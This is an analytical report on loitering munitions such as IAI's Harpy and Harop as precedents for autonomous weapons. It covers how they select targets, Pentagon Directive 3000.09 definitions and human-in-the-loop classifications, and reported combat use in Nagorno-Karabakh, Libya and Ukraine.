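# Loitering munitions as a precedent for autonomous weapons

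## How the Harpy and the Harop find their targets

A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that waits over an area for a target and destroys itself in striking it. Companies have developed these weapons since the 1980s. Most models now on sale carry a camera and a radio link so that an operator can watch the target and approve the strike. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) built the Harpy, one of the earliest loitering munitions, to find and destroy air-defence radars without a person choosing or approving each one. Many writers therefore cite it as an existing autonomous weapon, meaning one that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without a human choosing them. The Harop, which IAI developed from the Harpy, has a camera and an operator, though some analysts say it can also select and strike targets on its own.

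### The problem of the silent radar

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) places the loitering munition between the missile and the drone. A homing missile can correct its course, but it has little time or space to search, so whoever fires it must already have a target. A drone such as the American Reaper can search for hours, but it carries separate missiles and flies home afterwards. A loitering munition also searches, but its warhead is inside the aircraft and the strike destroys both. The important difference for human control is that the people who launch it may know what kind of object it will hit, but not when or exactly where.

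Air forces wanted loitering munitions to counter radar-guided anti-aircraft missiles. The United States lost more than 200 aircraft to such missiles in Vietnam, according to the journalist Kelsey Atherton in Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. One answer was the anti-radiation weapon, which homes in on a radar's radio emissions. But it has no signal to follow when the radar stops transmitting, and North Vietnamese crews defeated the early ones by switching their radars off and on, according to the National Museum of the USAF's *Northrop AGM-136A Tacit Rainbow*. Mobile radars were even harder to target, because a commander might know that one was in a district but not where it would be an hour later.

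The American HARM missile is fast, but Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, puts its time in the air at about four and a half minutes, so its crew has to fire it at a specific radar. He writes that the Harpy can stay up for more than two and a half hours and cover as much as 500 kilometres of ground. A radar crew can still switch off its radar when a Harpy is nearby, but the radar then can't guide missiles, which may help the attacker's other aircraft nearly as much as destroying it would.

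### A Harpy mission

The human decisions come before launch. People choose the area where the aircraft will circle and the radio frequencies it will search for. Those frequencies form its target profile, the set of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target. People also decide when to launch, and IAI advertises that they can do so without prior intelligence on the radar's location.

The aircraft then flies itself to the chosen area and begins to circle. This part of the automation matters little to the argument over autonomous weapons, because people have already fixed where the aircraft is going. The search matters more. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes a weapon that looks for preset frequencies and, on finding a match, can home in on the source and destroy it without immediate supervision by an operator. If two radars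 in the area both fit the profile, the weapon's programming determines which one it attacks. Scharre likewise writes that the human decides to destroy any enemy radars within a general area and period, and the Harpy selects the particular radar.

A target profile can only approximate what its user means to hit, as Bode and Watts point out, so a match does not confirm that the weapon has found its intended target. The only sensor they list for the Harpy is a radio-frequency seeker, which can detect the right kind of transmission but cannot show who or what is beside the antenna.

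After the match, the Harpy dives at the radar. If the radar shuts down during the dive, the Harpy breaks off and goes back to circling. No person orders this abort. Only the loss of the signal triggers it, so the Harpy would not break off if a bus pulled up next to the radar. Crews can program a newer version, the Harpy NG, to attack a secondary target or ditch in a set area if it does not find its primary target.

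The longer the aircraft can wait, the older the human decision can be by the time of the strike. Watts and Bode list an endurance of nine hours, based on IAI's current material, while Scharre gives two and a half. The higher figure may be for the Harpy NG, which flies longer than the original. Front lines and civilians can move during a nine-hour flight.

IAI calls the Harpy a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in its sales brochure, *HARPY* (2025). Arms makers rarely use the phrase so freely. The brochure is good evidence of what IAI wants buyers to believe the Harpy can do, but weaker evidence of how armed forces use it. Bode and Watts, citing the International Committee of the Red Cross, say it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded the Harpy in an autonomous mode.

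### The Harop and the Mini Harpy

Like the Harpy, the Harop flies to its waiting area on its own. An operator then takes over through a two-way data link, directs the aircraft towards the target area, picks a target from the video image and orders the attack. The aircraft tracks the target and dives on it, but the operator can still call off the attack. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) lists "autonomous platform operation" and "man-in-the-loop attack" as separate features, which fits a weapon that flies itself and leaves the choice of target to a person. The camera also allows the Harop to attack targets that emit no radar signal, including command posts, supply depots and tanks.

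Some analysts nonetheless describe the Harop as able to locate and attack targets with no human intervention, for instance by homing in on radar signals. Watts and Bode quote several of them beside IAI's account without choosing between the two. The confusion arises partly because published descriptions of the sensors differ. Airforce Technology, a trade publication, lists an anti-radar homing system along with the camera. Naval News' *Loitering Munitions*, a promotional article, describes the camera as replacing the radar seeker, and Watts and Bode list only cameras. The Harop might be able to hunt as the Harpy does, but only if it has a radar seeker. IAI's brochure adds to the confusion by describing the munition itself as seeking and identifying targets and planning an attack, and mentioning the human controller only in the next paragraph.

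IAI appears to sell the Harop as a weapon whose operator chooses the target, but public sources do not establish whether it has another mode. Watts and Bode acknowledge that they worked from brochures, press reports and social media, that they have neither used the weapons nor watched tests, and that they cannot say whether armed forces have put every latent function into service.

The Mini Harpy, which IAI unveiled in 2019, has both a radar seeker and a camera. IAI offers it with a "man in the loop" or with fully autonomous operation. In the supervised mode, the radar seeker can point the camera at a possible target, and the operator looks at the picture before approving the strike. The same aircraft can therefore be an autonomous weapon on one mission and not on the next, and an observer on the ground would have no obvious way to tell which.

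### Origins, sales and the quarrel over China

IAI claims more than 40 years of operational experience for the Harpy, which would put it in service by 1985. Watts and Bode say only that development began in the 1980s. They list China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users besides Israel. Work on the Harop reportedly began in the late 1990s, and IAI showed it publicly in 2009. Germany signed a contract that year and tested the weapon with a German surveillance drone, then decided against buying the combined system. Reported Harop customers include India, Morocco, Turkey and Azerbaijan, which has used it in combat. Taiwan has developed its own radar-hunting munition, the Chien Hsiang. Some observers call it a near-copy of the Harpy, but its makers say the likeness is a coincidence.

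The Chinese purchase caused the largest dispute. FlightGlobal dates it to 1994, while *Between Beijing and Washington* (Evron, 2013) places it in the late 1990s. *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China* (Shichor, 2005) says the two sides negotiated in the mid-1990s and Israel delivered about a hundred aircraft by 1999, for $55–70 million. Washington disliked the deal but did not explicitly object. In 2003 Israel agreed to renew China's stock of spare parts, and China sent components back to Israel for that purpose.

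By December 2004 American officials had concluded that this was an upgrade under another name. They feared that new sensors might find a radar even after its crew had used their oldest defence, switching it off. The United States demanded that Israel keep the Chinese-owned parts, and it suspended cooperation on several projects, including the Joint Strike Fighter. The two governments signed a memorandum in August 2005. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal*, a Washington expert said that ending the Harpy contract would be a first step. Globes' *Harpy UAV compromise with US* reported that Israel would not upgrade the aircraft and that, in exchange, Washington would stop asking for their confiscation. Evron traces Israel's 2007 export control law, which gave the foreign ministry a formal role in licensing, to this affair and to an earlier one over radar aircraft.

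According to Shichor, the United States objected because of the danger to Taiwan and to the US Seventh Fleet. The objection did not concern whether a person or the weapon selected the radar, so the affair was not an early limit on autonomous weapons, although people looking for such limits sometimes use it as an example.

The US Navy fielded an autonomous weapon, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, before the Harpy became known. The missile was in service from 1982 to 1994 and could fly a search pattern over the sea and attack a Soviet ship it found there. The Navy never fired it in combat. Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who trained on it, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire", because it could not reliably distinguish a warship from a merchant vessel and because a missile that found nothing was an expensive loss.

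Tacit Rainbow was closer to the Harpy. Aircraft were to release these missiles in swarms ahead of an attack, and each would patrol a preset area until a radar came on. Scharre assigns the project to the 1990s, but the Air Force museum records a first air launch in July 1984. GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (1991) argued against early production because the missile had proved unreliable in tests, after years of delay and rising cost. The Secretary of Defense cancelled it in December 1990. A later project, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, was more ambitious because it was to search for tanks, which do not emit radar signals that a missile can home in on. It also never got past development. For Tacit Rainbow, at least, the reasons GAO and the museum give are reliability, delay and cost, and neither mentions a principle that a person should choose the target.

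### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually classify these weapons by the operator's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and striking a target. With a human in the loop, an operator must approve each strike, as with the Harop when it is used as IAI advertises. *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (Center for the Study of the Drone, 2015) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human has decided on. The Harop, used as advertised, also fits this definition.

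A human on the loop can stop the weapon but does not have to approve the strike. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* gives the usual case, a weapon that must fire faster than a person could react. A loitering munition would work this way if its software picked the target and began the dive while the operator could only abort. A weapon that needs approval to strike can also have an abort button, so the button alone doesn't show which arrangement is in use. That depends on whether the weapon strikes when the operator does nothing.

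When operators are out of the loop, they can neither approve nor stop a strike. The standard example is the Harpy in the mode that IAI advertises. People still build it, set its frequencies and launch it. Those choices limit what it can do, but no person chooses which particular radar it strikes or when.

The labels "on the loop" and "in the loop" are not applied consistently. Bode and Watts reproduce a scale, based on work by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, on which a person who approves a target that the machine has found is only on the loop. Elsewhere in the same report, they follow the manufacturers in describing operators who authorise strikes on "system-designated targets" as in the loop. If a Mini Harpy's radar seeker found a target and its operator approved the strike, the operator would be on the loop according to the scale but in the loop according to the manufacturers.

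### Three meanings of "precedent"

Some people who call the Harpy a precedent mean that it proves autonomous weapons can exist. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US policy group ARI, lists Harpy-class munitions with naval and air-defence systems as evidence that autonomy in weapons is about half a century old. It is hard to dispute that such weapons can be built, and the Tomahawk missile is further evidence of this. The Harpy is weaker evidence that they have been used in war, because it is unclear whether anyone has used it in its autonomous mode.

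Bode and Watts use "precedent" to mean habit. They argue that states have set precedents for how much human control counts as acceptable by buying and operating loitering munitions over decades, without open debate. On this view, the supervised weapons matter as much as the Harpy. Having an operator approve whatever target the sensor detects, with little time or information, may come to seem like sufficient control simply because many armies work that way. Showing this requires evidence of how operators behave and what governments come to tolerate, which a list of technical features does not provide.

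The Harpy is a test case for anyone drafting a law on autonomous weapons. Drafters who exclude it have to explain why a weapon that selects which radar to attack does not qualify, and if they include it, the law will cover a weapon that several states already own. The Mini Harpy is harder to classify. A definition based on what a weapon can do covers every Mini Harpy with the autonomous option, including those whose operators approve each strike. If the definition is based on how a weapon is used, whether it covers a Mini Harpy depends on the mode the crew selects.

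## How the Harpy became the standard example of an autonomous weapon, 2012 to 2021

The Harpy was in service long before any government had a policy on autonomous weapons. The United States adopted the first, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, according to a former Pentagon official writing in War on the Rocks. Many later writers have borrowed its definitions. Scharre led the group that drafted the directive. He then joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, where he used the Harpy as his main example of a weapon that already meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

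### The Pentagon's definitions

The Department of Defense revised *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the revision keeps the original definition of an autonomous weapon system, which covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after activation, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

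Whether the Harpy is an autonomous weapon under the directive depends on what counts as a specific target group. The directive's 2023 text gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example, and it excludes general classes or types of target, such as one model of tank. A Harpy crew chooses radio frequencies and an area, which describes a type of radar rather than a particular radar or group of radars, so the Harpy is an autonomous weapon under this definition.

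*The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2021) is less definite. It places the Harpy between the two upper tiers of autonomy, partly because crews commonly program specific objectives into it before launch, but those objectives only narrow the search. The two tiers differ in whether an operator can override the weapon, and the Pentagon counts both as autonomous.

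Other parts of the definitions are ambiguous. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, objected that "select" might mean no more than "detect". The 2023 text defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement. This only partly answers Roff, because a semi-autonomous weapon may also identify possible targets if an operator keeps the decision to engage. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* argues that many existing weapons fit several of the definitions, depending on their operating mode. The Mini Harpy is one such weapon. The 2023 text resolves this, at least for internal approval, by treating a weapon with both modes as autonomous.

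That approval is demanding, but the directive does not ban anything. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* stresses that it does not require a human in the loop either. Under the 2023 text, an American Harpy would need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defense waived the review for urgent military need. The directive exempts supervised defences against incoming attacks, as well as weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. An aircraft that found radars by itself and jammed them instead of destroying them could therefore skip the review.

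In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. The directive applies only to the US Department of Defense, so it has never restricted Israel's Harpy or its buyers, but it gave people a way to classify the weapon.

### The HARM and the Harpy

In *Army of None*, Scharre divides a weapon system into a sensor that searches for targets, something that decides whether to attack, and a munition that attacks. For an air-to-air missile, these are the aircraft's radar, the pilot and the missile. Scharre calls a loitering munition a complete weapon system because, like the Harpy, it contains all three. People can launch the Harpy before anyone has found the radar it will attack.

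He compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also targets radars. The HARM has a range of at least 90 kilometres and a top speed of more than 1,200 kilometres an hour. At that speed, it would cover 90 kilometres in about four and a half minutes. The Harpy covers up to 500 kilometres in two and a half hours, an average of 200 kilometres an hour. It flies at about a sixth of the HARM's speed but has 33 times as long to find a target. With the nine-hour endurance listed in IAI's current material, it would have 120 times as long.

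The 500 kilometres is the distance flown, and Scharre gives no figure for the area searched. A Harpy circling over one district may pass the same hill many times. That is still useful against a radar crew that switches its set on for a few minutes an hour, because the Harpy can be overhead when the radar comes on. A HARM will probably fail if it arrives while the radar is off, so the crew launching it needs a particular radar to fire at.

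The Harpy and the HARM both recognise a radar by its transmissions, so the Harpy needs no more intelligence than the HARM. They differ in how long and how far each can search after a person launches it. In Scharre's words, "freedom, not intelligence" defines an autonomous weapon.

The British Brimstone missile provides a better test of the claim, because Scharre can compare two weapons with the same recognition software. In one mode, a pilot fires several Brimstones into a "kill box", a bounded area in which they may attack, and the missiles divide the targets among themselves. In one demonstration, three missiles hit three target vehicles and ignored neutral vehicles nearby. Scharre still calls the weapon semi-autonomous because it cannot loiter, so the pilot has to know that there are enemy vehicles in the box. He would call an aircraft with the same seeker and software autonomous if it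 could patrol the box and wait for vehicles to arrive.

Other weapons have freedom in either space or time, but hardly any in the other. The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon scatters 40 small warheads over several acres, but each can search for only a few seconds. A land mine may wait for years but cannot move. The CAPTOR, a moored naval mine that released a homing torpedo, had a published range of 8,000 yards (about seven kilometres), and Scharre considers it much closer to a loitering munition.

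This makes autonomy a matter of degree, and Scharre does not say how many minutes or kilometres are enough to make a weapon autonomous. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) describes an intermediate case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the swarm would have to search the area for them one by one. It is unclear whether the operator has still chosen those targets. Twenty minutes is longer than a HARM's flight and much shorter than a Harpy's. Comparing the two weapons is persuasive largely because they differ so much, so it helps less with cases in between.

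### Which loitering munitions fit the definition

Scharre classes some loitering munitions as semi-autonomous because they have a radio link through which a person approves each target, and he describes the Harop as having such a link. In an article for Brookings, Atherton mistakenly reports that Scharre defines loitering munitions as a type of fully autonomous weapon, in which no human can intervene. The mistake is understandable, because Scharre introduces loitering munitions as "one example" of fully autonomous weapons and makes the distinction a few sentences later.

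The Council on Foreign Relations also does not count a loitering munition as an autonomous weapon if a person designates its target before it begins waiting for the right moment to strike.

The table applies the directive's definitions to the weapons discussed so far.

| Weapon and use | What a person chooses | Class under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, fired at a known radar | A particular radar | Semi-autonomous |
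| Harpy, as IAI advertises it | Frequencies, an area and a launch time | Autonomous |
| Harop, as IAI advertises it | A particular target on the video image | Semi-autonomous |
| Mini Harpy | A particular target, or only a type and an area | Depends on the mode, but the autonomous mode triggers the review |
| A loitering munition that strikes unless its operator aborts | A type of target and an area | Autonomous, operator-supervised |

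A company's description of its product may not match how people use it. Just Security discusses the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril has marketed as having an operator "on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to engage. By that account, users operate the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon, even though it may be able to complete an attack by itself.

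### Why so few states built one

In the CNAS essay *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), Scharre reported finding only one weapon in use that loitered over a wide area and chose its own targets, the Harpy. Its technology was not especially sophisticated, and states had been able to build something like it for decades. Many countries had built systems to protect vehicles from incoming rockets, but the Harpy remained an exception. This called into question the common assumption that states would readily use simple autonomous weapons in uncluttered places and would hesitate only over more sophisticated ones.

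"Only one" referred to the number of designs and was probably too low. *Army of None* lists Chile among the Harpy's buyers, along with the four countries already named, and mentions reports that China had reverse-engineered its own version. But even two or three designs would be few for an idea that old.

Most of his explanation comes from Bryan McGrath, the retired officer who trained on the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile. The missile could fly farther than its ship's sensors could detect, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find the target first. The target kept moving after that, so the longer the missile flew, the larger the area in which the enemy ship might be, and the more likely the missile was to meet a merchant ship first. McGrath thought commanders might have accepted the risk in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but would have struggled to get permission in a smaller conflict.

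*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) gives a similar reason for the end of the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System. Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, wrote the paper for CNAS. The weapon could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. It worked in tests, but the Pentagon's leaders did not field it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over a larger area or a longer flight. A data link would have helped, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something to attack. Worry about the weapon's choice of target was decisive here, unlike in the published reasons for cancelling Tacit Rainbow.

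Radars emit distinctive signals that a weapon can match, so fear of mistakes explains the shortage of radar-hunting weapons less well than it explains the reluctance to let weapons hunt ships and vehicles.

Scharre's other main explanation is the waste that McGrath described. A modern missile can cost more than a million dollars, so commanders want to know that there is a target before they launch, and then they have less need for a weapon that can search. But supervised loitering munitions are also expendable, and Scharre says they are widely used, so cost alone cannot explain why armed forces preferred them to unsupervised ones. Cost is also a weaker objection to the Harpy than to an anti-ship missile, because a Harpy that destroys nothing may still frighten crews into switching off their radars.

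The data link seems to me to be the missing part of the explanation, and McGrath's own preferences point that way.

McGrath said the feature he would most want in a future weapon was a communications link rather than autonomy, because the crew could then update the target in flight and divert the missile if the target was gone. While communications work, an operator can provide much of the benefit of autonomous search with less risk of a mistake. IAI added such a link to the Harop.

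If this is right, the shortage was unlikely to last. Scharre warned that jamming would leave weapons to rely on their own software. He also expected reusable drones to remove the problem of waste, because a drone that finds nothing can fly home. But his evidence is thin, and he offers it cautiously. It is largely one officer's recollection of one American missile, so it cannot explain why countries such as France or Russia did not build a Harpy.

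### Eight decades of autonomous functions

Work's 2021 paper proposes seven principles for using autonomous functions in combat, intended to preserve human judgement and responsibility. It also places weapons like the Harpy in a longer history, beginning with the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped American torpedo that homed in on the sound of German submarines and first saw combat in May 1943. The Bat, a radar-guided anti-ship bomb, followed in 1945, and heat-seeking air-to-air missiles in 1958. In 2003, American forces in Iraq used a bomb that released Sensor Fuzed warheads. Work concludes that autonomous functions have proved effective, reliable and safe over eight decades.

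Most of these weapons are semi-autonomous by Work's account, because a person chose the target or the group of targets. He divides autonomous weapons into three types: static ones such as the CAPTOR mine, supervised air defences such as Patriot and Aegis, and "bounded search weapons", such as the Harpy, which search for targets within a set area. Work's two American examples of bounded search weapons are the Tomahawk missile, which the Navy never used in combat, and the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, which the Pentagon never fielded. The eight decades of experience therefore include no American combat use of anything like the Harpy. This history better supports Work's other claim, that the United States has been cautious about such weapons.

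Work also writes that people often call bounded search weapons "loitering weapons". A reader who took that as a definition could repeat Atherton's mistake of counting every loitering munition as autonomous.

Work acknowledged in an interview with Scharre for *Army of None* that loitering weapons differ in kind from homing missiles, but said of the nervousness about them, "I don't worry about that at all." He said commanders would estimate the danger to others in the area before launching, as they do now, and that a person would always make the targeting decision, because a person launches the weapon and specifies what types of target it may hit. The directive uses a narrower test, under which choosing a type of target does not count as selecting a target. The same Harpy strike could therefore count as a human's choice of target by Work's reasoning but not under the directive.

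AGORA, a database linked to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, includes the Department of Defense directive among its AI policy documents. The entry indexes the directive by risk and governance strategy, so it adds little on loitering munitions.

### Radars as an easy case

A radar is an unusually easy target for a machine to recognise because, unlike a tank or a person, it transmits a signal that a weapon can compare with a list. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told Scharre that using an autonomous weapon against enemy radars was fairly straightforward and that he did not expect many people to object. He thought it might be possible "relatively soon", although the Harpy had existed for decades. He also said that the Pentagon had never had anything "remotely close to autonomously lethal", which overlooks the Tomahawk missile.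 Evidently, these weapons were not yet the obvious examples of autonomous weapons, even to a senior Pentagon official.

Recognising vehicles and people is harder than finding radars, and the software that does it usually works differently. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) contrasts the fixed rules of older systems such as Aegis and Patriot with machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from training data. Engineers can trace how a fixed rule produced a result, but they often cannot do this with a trained model, and the model's accuracy may fall sharply in conditions unlike those it trained on. For example, ARI says a model trained on overhead images of Houston would not perform well on images of Russia or Germany. Atherton adds that bad weather can defeat a camera and that software can mistake a tree for a person. Even if the Harpy reliably finds radars, that is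 not evidence that a camera-guided weapon can reliably find soldiers.

The Harpy can serve as an example of an autonomous weapon even though radars are easy to recognise, because the directive's definition does not depend on what the target is or how the weapon recognises it. Someone who launches a weapon without knowing which object it will hit has to predict what will be in the area later, whether the weapon is searching for radars or trucks. An easily recognised target makes the weapon less likely to pick the wrong object, but the commander still does not know who will be near the target when the weapon hits it.

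The reply justifies citing the Harpy to show what kind of decision armed forces have delegated, but not to show that delegation will be safe when targets are harder to identify. Brimstone is slightly better evidence of that because it did distinguish between vehicles, but only in a demonstration and in a mode that requires the pilot to know that targets are there.

Work would object that human recognition is also poor. He cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused, and people made most of those errors. This is a good reason to want better recognition software, but it does not establish that a weapon searching alone would make fewer errors than the people it replaced. One of Work's main examples, the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner, concerns software that might have helped a warship's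 crew.

### The example in 2026

By 2026 the Harpy had become historical background. Just Security's article appeared in July, after a White House memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. It mentions the Harpy to show that the ability to field fully autonomous weapons is older than many people realise, and it calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The qualifier fits the article's view that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on whether its users choose to let it act alone, whereas the definition covers only what the weapon can do. The article's present-day example is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence has described as autonomous.

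ARI lists the Harpy with Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as long-established autonomous weapons. The grouping is loose because the other three are defensive systems whose crews can intervene, while the Harpy attacks without supervision. The list's footnote cites two works, both by Scharre, and Atherton's account of the Harpy also comes from Scharre's *Army of None*. The example has become standard partly because writers keep returning to the same source, so their agreement is not independent evidence that any armed force has used the Harpy as Scharre describes.

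## Loitering munitions in Nagorno-Karabakh, Libya and Ukraine, 2016 to 2026

It is unclear whether anyone has used the Harpy in its autonomous mode, so most of the combat evidence concerns newer loitering munitions with cameras and radio links. Videos and photographs of wrecked vehicles often show what these weapons hit, but rarely whether a person or the software chose the target. Many claims about how targets were chosen come from the manufacturers.

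### A catalogue built from public sources

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states have acquired between them. Three are mainly for use against radars, eight against armoured vehicles, and 13 against soldiers and light vehicles. A few, such as the British Fire Shadow, never entered service. Bode and Watts compiled the entries from public sources, preferring material published by manufacturers and defence ministries where possible.

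All 24 loitering munitions appear to navigate by themselves to some extent. Most manufacturers advertise that an operator must approve the strike, and most of the weapons are also said to let the operator call it off. At least eight appear to have software that recognises targets or objects. Bode and Watts concluded in April 2023 that direct human approval was a widely accepted principle, but that the weapons also seemed to have a latent ability to attack without it.

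Sources from January 2023 or earlier refer to AI in only two of the 24 weapons, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. Oddly, the Lancet-3 is not among the eight with recognition software. Some recognition software does not use machine learning, and companies use words such as "AI" and "autonomous" loosely, so the figure of two reflects how the weapons were described rather than what they can do.

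The finding about operator approval has a similar weakness, because it depends heavily on advertising. Companies may exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to buyers and play it down when the United Nations asks. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Bode and Watts quote, says the "autonomy" in a sales pitch often means only that the weapon steers itself towards a target a person has already identified.

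### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2016 and 2020

In April 2016 Azerbaijan and Armenia fought briefly over Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory that both claimed. Footage appears to show an Azerbaijani Harop loitering munition overhead, and a spokesman for Armenia's defence ministry said that one had hit a bus and killed seven military volunteers. Bode and Watts list this as the suspected first use of a loitering munition in combat. They also cite reports that American special forces used the small Switchblade in Afghanistan, and the US Army honoured procurement staff in 2015 for delivering more than 4,000 of them, so the Harop may not have been the first.

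Time magazine suggested that the seven may have been the first people killed by a "killer robot". Bode and Watts think too little is known about the strike to judge. But a bus does not transmit radar signals, so a Harop searching for radars would have had no signal to home in on. More likely, an operator saw the bus on camera and chose to attack it.

Azerbaijan used loitering munitions much more widely in the war of 27 September to 10 November 2020. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks arms transfers, estimates Azerbaijan's stock at 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers, all of Israeli design. Azerbaijan seems to have aimed them first at radars and anti-aircraft missile launchers, and later at artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers gathering behind the front. Armenia's own loitering munition, the HRSH, achieved little.

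The military effect was substantial, but it is hard to determine how much each weapon contributed. Oryx, a website that counts destroyed equipment from photographs and videos, recorded Armenian losses that included tanks, rocket launchers, missile systems and radars. Loitering munitions contributed to these losses, but the images do not show which type of weapon made each strike. Azerbaijan also used the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, a reusable drone that fires missiles, and much of the press coverage concerned its attacks on tanks and air defences. About 4,000 Armenian soldiers died, and nobody has published a reliable figure for how many of them loitering munitions killed. Azerbaijan posted strike videos daily and played them on large screens in Baku, so the visual record probably includes more hits than misses.

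There is much less evidence about who chose the targets. A video from October 2020 seems to show a Harop destroying a radar from an S-300 air-defence system. The analyst Joël Postma writes that Azerbaijan flew old, remotely piloted biplanes towards Armenian air defences, and that Harops then homed in on the radars that tracked them. If so, the Harop worked much as the Harpy does. But published descriptions differ on whether the Harop has a radar seeker, and IAI says an operator selects the target on video. An operator could also have directed a Harop to a radar that another sensor had located.

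Elbit Systems, which makes the SkyStriker, calls it "fully autonomous" and in the same sentence says it strikes "operator-designated targets". An Elbit official described choosing a target as "really just dragging an icon on the screen", and the company says the operator can abort until two seconds before impact. Operators of the Orbiter 1K reportedly watch its video throughout the mission, although a 2015 trade report described the weapon as scanning an area and destroying what it detected. The war did not establish that any of these weapons had picked its own target, though it did show that a fairly small country could use them to great effect.

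### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim of an autonomous attack comes from the Libyan civil war. In March 2020 the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord was fighting Russian-backed forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts described the fighting in a report dated March 2021, and one paragraph of the report made headlines around the world that May and June.

The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous systems had been set up to attack without a data link to an operator. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a seven-kilogram quadcopter that has a range of ten kilometres and can fly for about half an hour.

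This wording is ambiguous. The "or" means that ordinary armed drones may have hit the convoys. The panel also wrote that the aircraft had "remotely engaged" the troops, an odd way to describe weapons with no link to an operator. It reported heavy casualties in the battle but did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or which mode it was in. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the panel could not provide evidence to corroborate autonomous use.

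Even a Kargu-2 that attacked without a data link may not have chosen its target. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that the drone may only have locked on to something and tracked it, as a heat-seeking missile does. If it could instead carry out every step of a strike and tell many kinds of target apart, it would fit most definitions of an autonomous weapon. The paper says the truth probably lay between these two possibilities and that it was "impossible to say" whether anyone had crossed the threshold.

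STM has changed how it describes the drone's autonomy. In 2018 it advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", and its promotional video showed the drone identifying a parked pick-up truck and striking it. The video also advertised fire-and-forget attacks on coordinates entered by the user. After the UN report, STM said in its brochures that the operator carries out the strike. Its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button".

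Bode and Watts think that STM changed its description of the Kargu rather than the drone itself. An engineer who had worked on the Kargu told CEPA's Federico Borsari in October 2023 that it was not programmed to attack without human supervision. The engineer was in a position to know, but was hardly neutral. STM had a commercial reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy in 2018 and a reputational reason to deny it in 2021, so its statements do not settle what happened in Libya.

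Tripoli's forces also used a Kargu-2 to strike a Russian-made Pantsir air-defence system. A photograph from April 2020 shows the fuselage of a Polish Warmate loitering munition in Libya, but its operator is unknown.

### Russian and Ukrainian munitions from 2022

Photographs from Kyiv began to show a Russian loitering munition, the KUB, in March 2022. Several of the munitions had failed to explode. Ukrainian officials said that one had set fire to a roof in the city's Podil district. Many English-language reports said that the KUB used AI to recognise targets. Bode and Watts traced the claim to a fact sheet from the Kalashnikov Group, the parent of the KUB's maker, ZALA Aero. The fact sheet describes a recognition system that ZALA was developing and does not mention the KUB.

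Kalashnikov says the KUB attacks either coordinates entered by hand or a target based on an image. Bode and Watts take the second option to mean that the KUB may search for something that matches a stored picture. It is unclear whether an operator checks the match before the strike.

ZALA's Lancet-3 became more important, and Russia used it in large numbers from October 2022, mainly in eastern and southern Ukraine. It weighs 12 kilograms and can fly for about 40 minutes. Oryx's collection of videos shows it attacking trucks, tanks, air defences and radars with varying accuracy. It appeared to be designed mainly for stationary targets, and in several videos soldiers run away seconds before it hits.

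ZALA describes the Lancet-3 as "capable of autonomously locating and striking a given target", but a person may have supplied the "given" target. The weapon also sends back video so that an operator can inspect the target before the strike. The journalist David Hambling reported in 2022 that it could fly to a holding area and find a target with its camera, without human guidance. It would be an autonomous weapon if no one then had to approve the strike, but these descriptions of its capabilities are not evidence that Russian crews use it that way.

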